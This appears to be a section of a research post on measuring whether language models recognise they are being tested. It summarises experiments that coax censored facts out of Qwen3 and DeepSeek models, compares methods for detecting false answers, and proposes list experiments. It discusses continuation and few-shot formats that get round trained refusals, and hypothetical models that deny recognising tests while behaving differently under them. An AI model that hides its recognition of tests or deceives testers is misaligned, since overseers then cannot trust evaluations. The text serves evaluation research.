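For *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 questions on 12 such subjects and collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model. They asked two Qwen3 models the questions in different ways, and another model scored the accuracy and completeness of each answer from 0 to 100. The uncensored model received a score of 94.

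Qwen3-32B scored 43 when asked ordinary questions. It scored 66 when the prompt began with 16 examples of truthful answers to unrelated questions, and 63 when the researchers presented the question as part of a text to continue, in which a censored AI has just answered and an "Unbiased AI" speaks next. Instructing the model to be completely honest raised its score to only 52. For the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, further training on honesty in general worked best, raising the score from 17 to 40.

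The two prompting methods also worked on larger models. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 15 to 83 when given text to continue and to 77 when given examples. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of the best methods work by making it harder for the model to hide information, not by encouraging honesty. Even examples of ordinary chat unrelated to truthfulness helped noticeably. This supports the idea that an unfamiliar format can get around trained habits, but both formats differed from ordinary chat much more than a list question would.

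The researchers also tried to detect which of the models' answers were false. The table shows each method's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of false answers it labels false and the share of true answers it labels true. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model judges the answer as if another model had written it | 86.3% | 83.2% |
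| The model says whether its own answer was inaccurate | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Linear probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |
| An uncensored model judges the answer | 91.8% | 96.3% |

Qwen3-VL-8B reported inaccuracies in 52% of its true answers but only 21% of its false ones. It judged the accuracy of the same answers fairly well when they were presented as another model's. A study of evaluation awareness should therefore also include a direct question that presents the transcript as another model's.

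Nobody appears to have run a list experiment on these models, but it would be easy. The sensitive item could be "Soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989", placed among control items about history on which the model's opinion varies. The tester would choose facts that the model had stated correctly under other methods, so the true rate of agreement should be close to 100%. If the model agreed with the statement in 40% of direct answers and the list experiment produced an estimate of 90%, the list would have recovered most of the agreement that direct questions missed.

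This result would need two further checks. The tester should replace the sensitive item with a false but equally critical claim, such as an invented massacre, because the list might just make the model more willing to agree with criticism of China. The tester should also try control items with obvious answers, like those in Chupilkin's experiment on moral views. These would reveal the model's answer to the sensitive item, so if the list worked equally well with them, the result would be due to the format rather than privacy.

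Success would not show that lists can detect evaluation awareness. A model knows about Tiananmen Square in every conversation, but it has to recognize each test as it happens, often from weak clues. These models also learned in training not to state certain facts, which differs from deciding to deceive a tester. Still, if lists couldn't recover facts that a model demonstrably knows, we would have little reason to expect them to reveal an unspoken suspicion that it is being tested.

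### The methods compared

| Method | What it measures | Access needed | Single transcripts? | Main source of error | Evidence on models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Ability to identify a test when asked, and willingness to say so | Text | Yes | The question creates suspicion, or the model answers falsely | AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89 in the study by Li and colleagues, but many false positives elsewhere |
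| List experiment | Share of rollouts in which the model counts the statement as true | Text | No | Miscounting, and control items that change or hide nothing | Chupilkin tested moral views; no results on evaluation awareness |
| Randomized response | The same share, with added noise | Text and a source of chance | No | Faulty randomization, careless answers and lack of real privacy | No results on evaluation awareness; models often randomize badly |
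| Association measures | Mostly links between ideas learned in training | Text, or the ability to retrain the model | Seldom | The link may have nothing to do with the present conversation | They reveal stereotypes; a trained token classified about 65% of prompts correctly |
| Probe | Whatever separates the two groups of examples in the activations | Model internals | Yes | Format and topic | AUROC above 0.7 in six models for Heidari and colleagues, but unreliable on the model that marks tests |
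| Behavioral difference | Change in recognition multiplied by its effect on behavior | Text | No | The added line may work as an instruction | Large in some models and tasks, small in others |

### When the methods disagree

Results can differ almost as much between two versions of the same method as between two different methods. Li and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 several direct questions about the same transcripts. On two benchmarks, asking where the conversation came from gave an average score of 0.60, while asking whether it was authentic gave at least 0.95. A tester therefore can't conclude much from a 15-point difference between a list and a direct question without trying several wordings of each.

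Suppose the direct question gives a rate of 20% and the list, which has passed its checks, gives 35%. The model has probably denied recognizing some of the tests. If the coded question also gives about 35%, the model was probably avoiding certain words. The tester should also run both the direct question and the list on real conversations, because if the list raises the rate by 15 points there too, it may only be making the model more likely to agree.

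If the direct estimate is higher than the list estimate, the plain question may have created suspicion, or the list may have missed cases. The prompts that announce a test can help separate these explanations because they show how many cases the list misses.

When a probe indicates that a model recognizes an evaluation but the model denies it in every format, the probe may be responding to the layout of an exam question. The tester can check this the same way as with concept poisoning, by placing the same question in a message about homework.

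Probe results can also differ from behavior for reasons unrelated to honesty. Heidari and colleagues compared versions of the Olmo models from successive stages of training. The signal their probe detected was present before the models were trained to follow instructions, grew during that training and then stayed about the same. Steering the models along the probe's direction had a larger effect after each successive stage. A model can therefore become more responsive to a signal without the signal becoming easier to detect.

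The most worrying result would be a model that behaves much better when the prompt announces a test but denies in every format that it recognizes tests. The tester should first use the alternative lines described earlier to check that the announcement didn't just work as an instruction. Even if the announcement passes that check, the result wouldn't show that the model had recognized the unannounced tests, though a model that lies consistently could hide its recognition in its answers to every survey question.

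Agreement between methods is most informative when the methods can fail in different ways. The direct question and the list both rely on the model's self-reports, so if both give 35%, both may be wrong for the same reason. If a probe with known error rates also gave 35%, that would be much stronger evidence that the figure is right.
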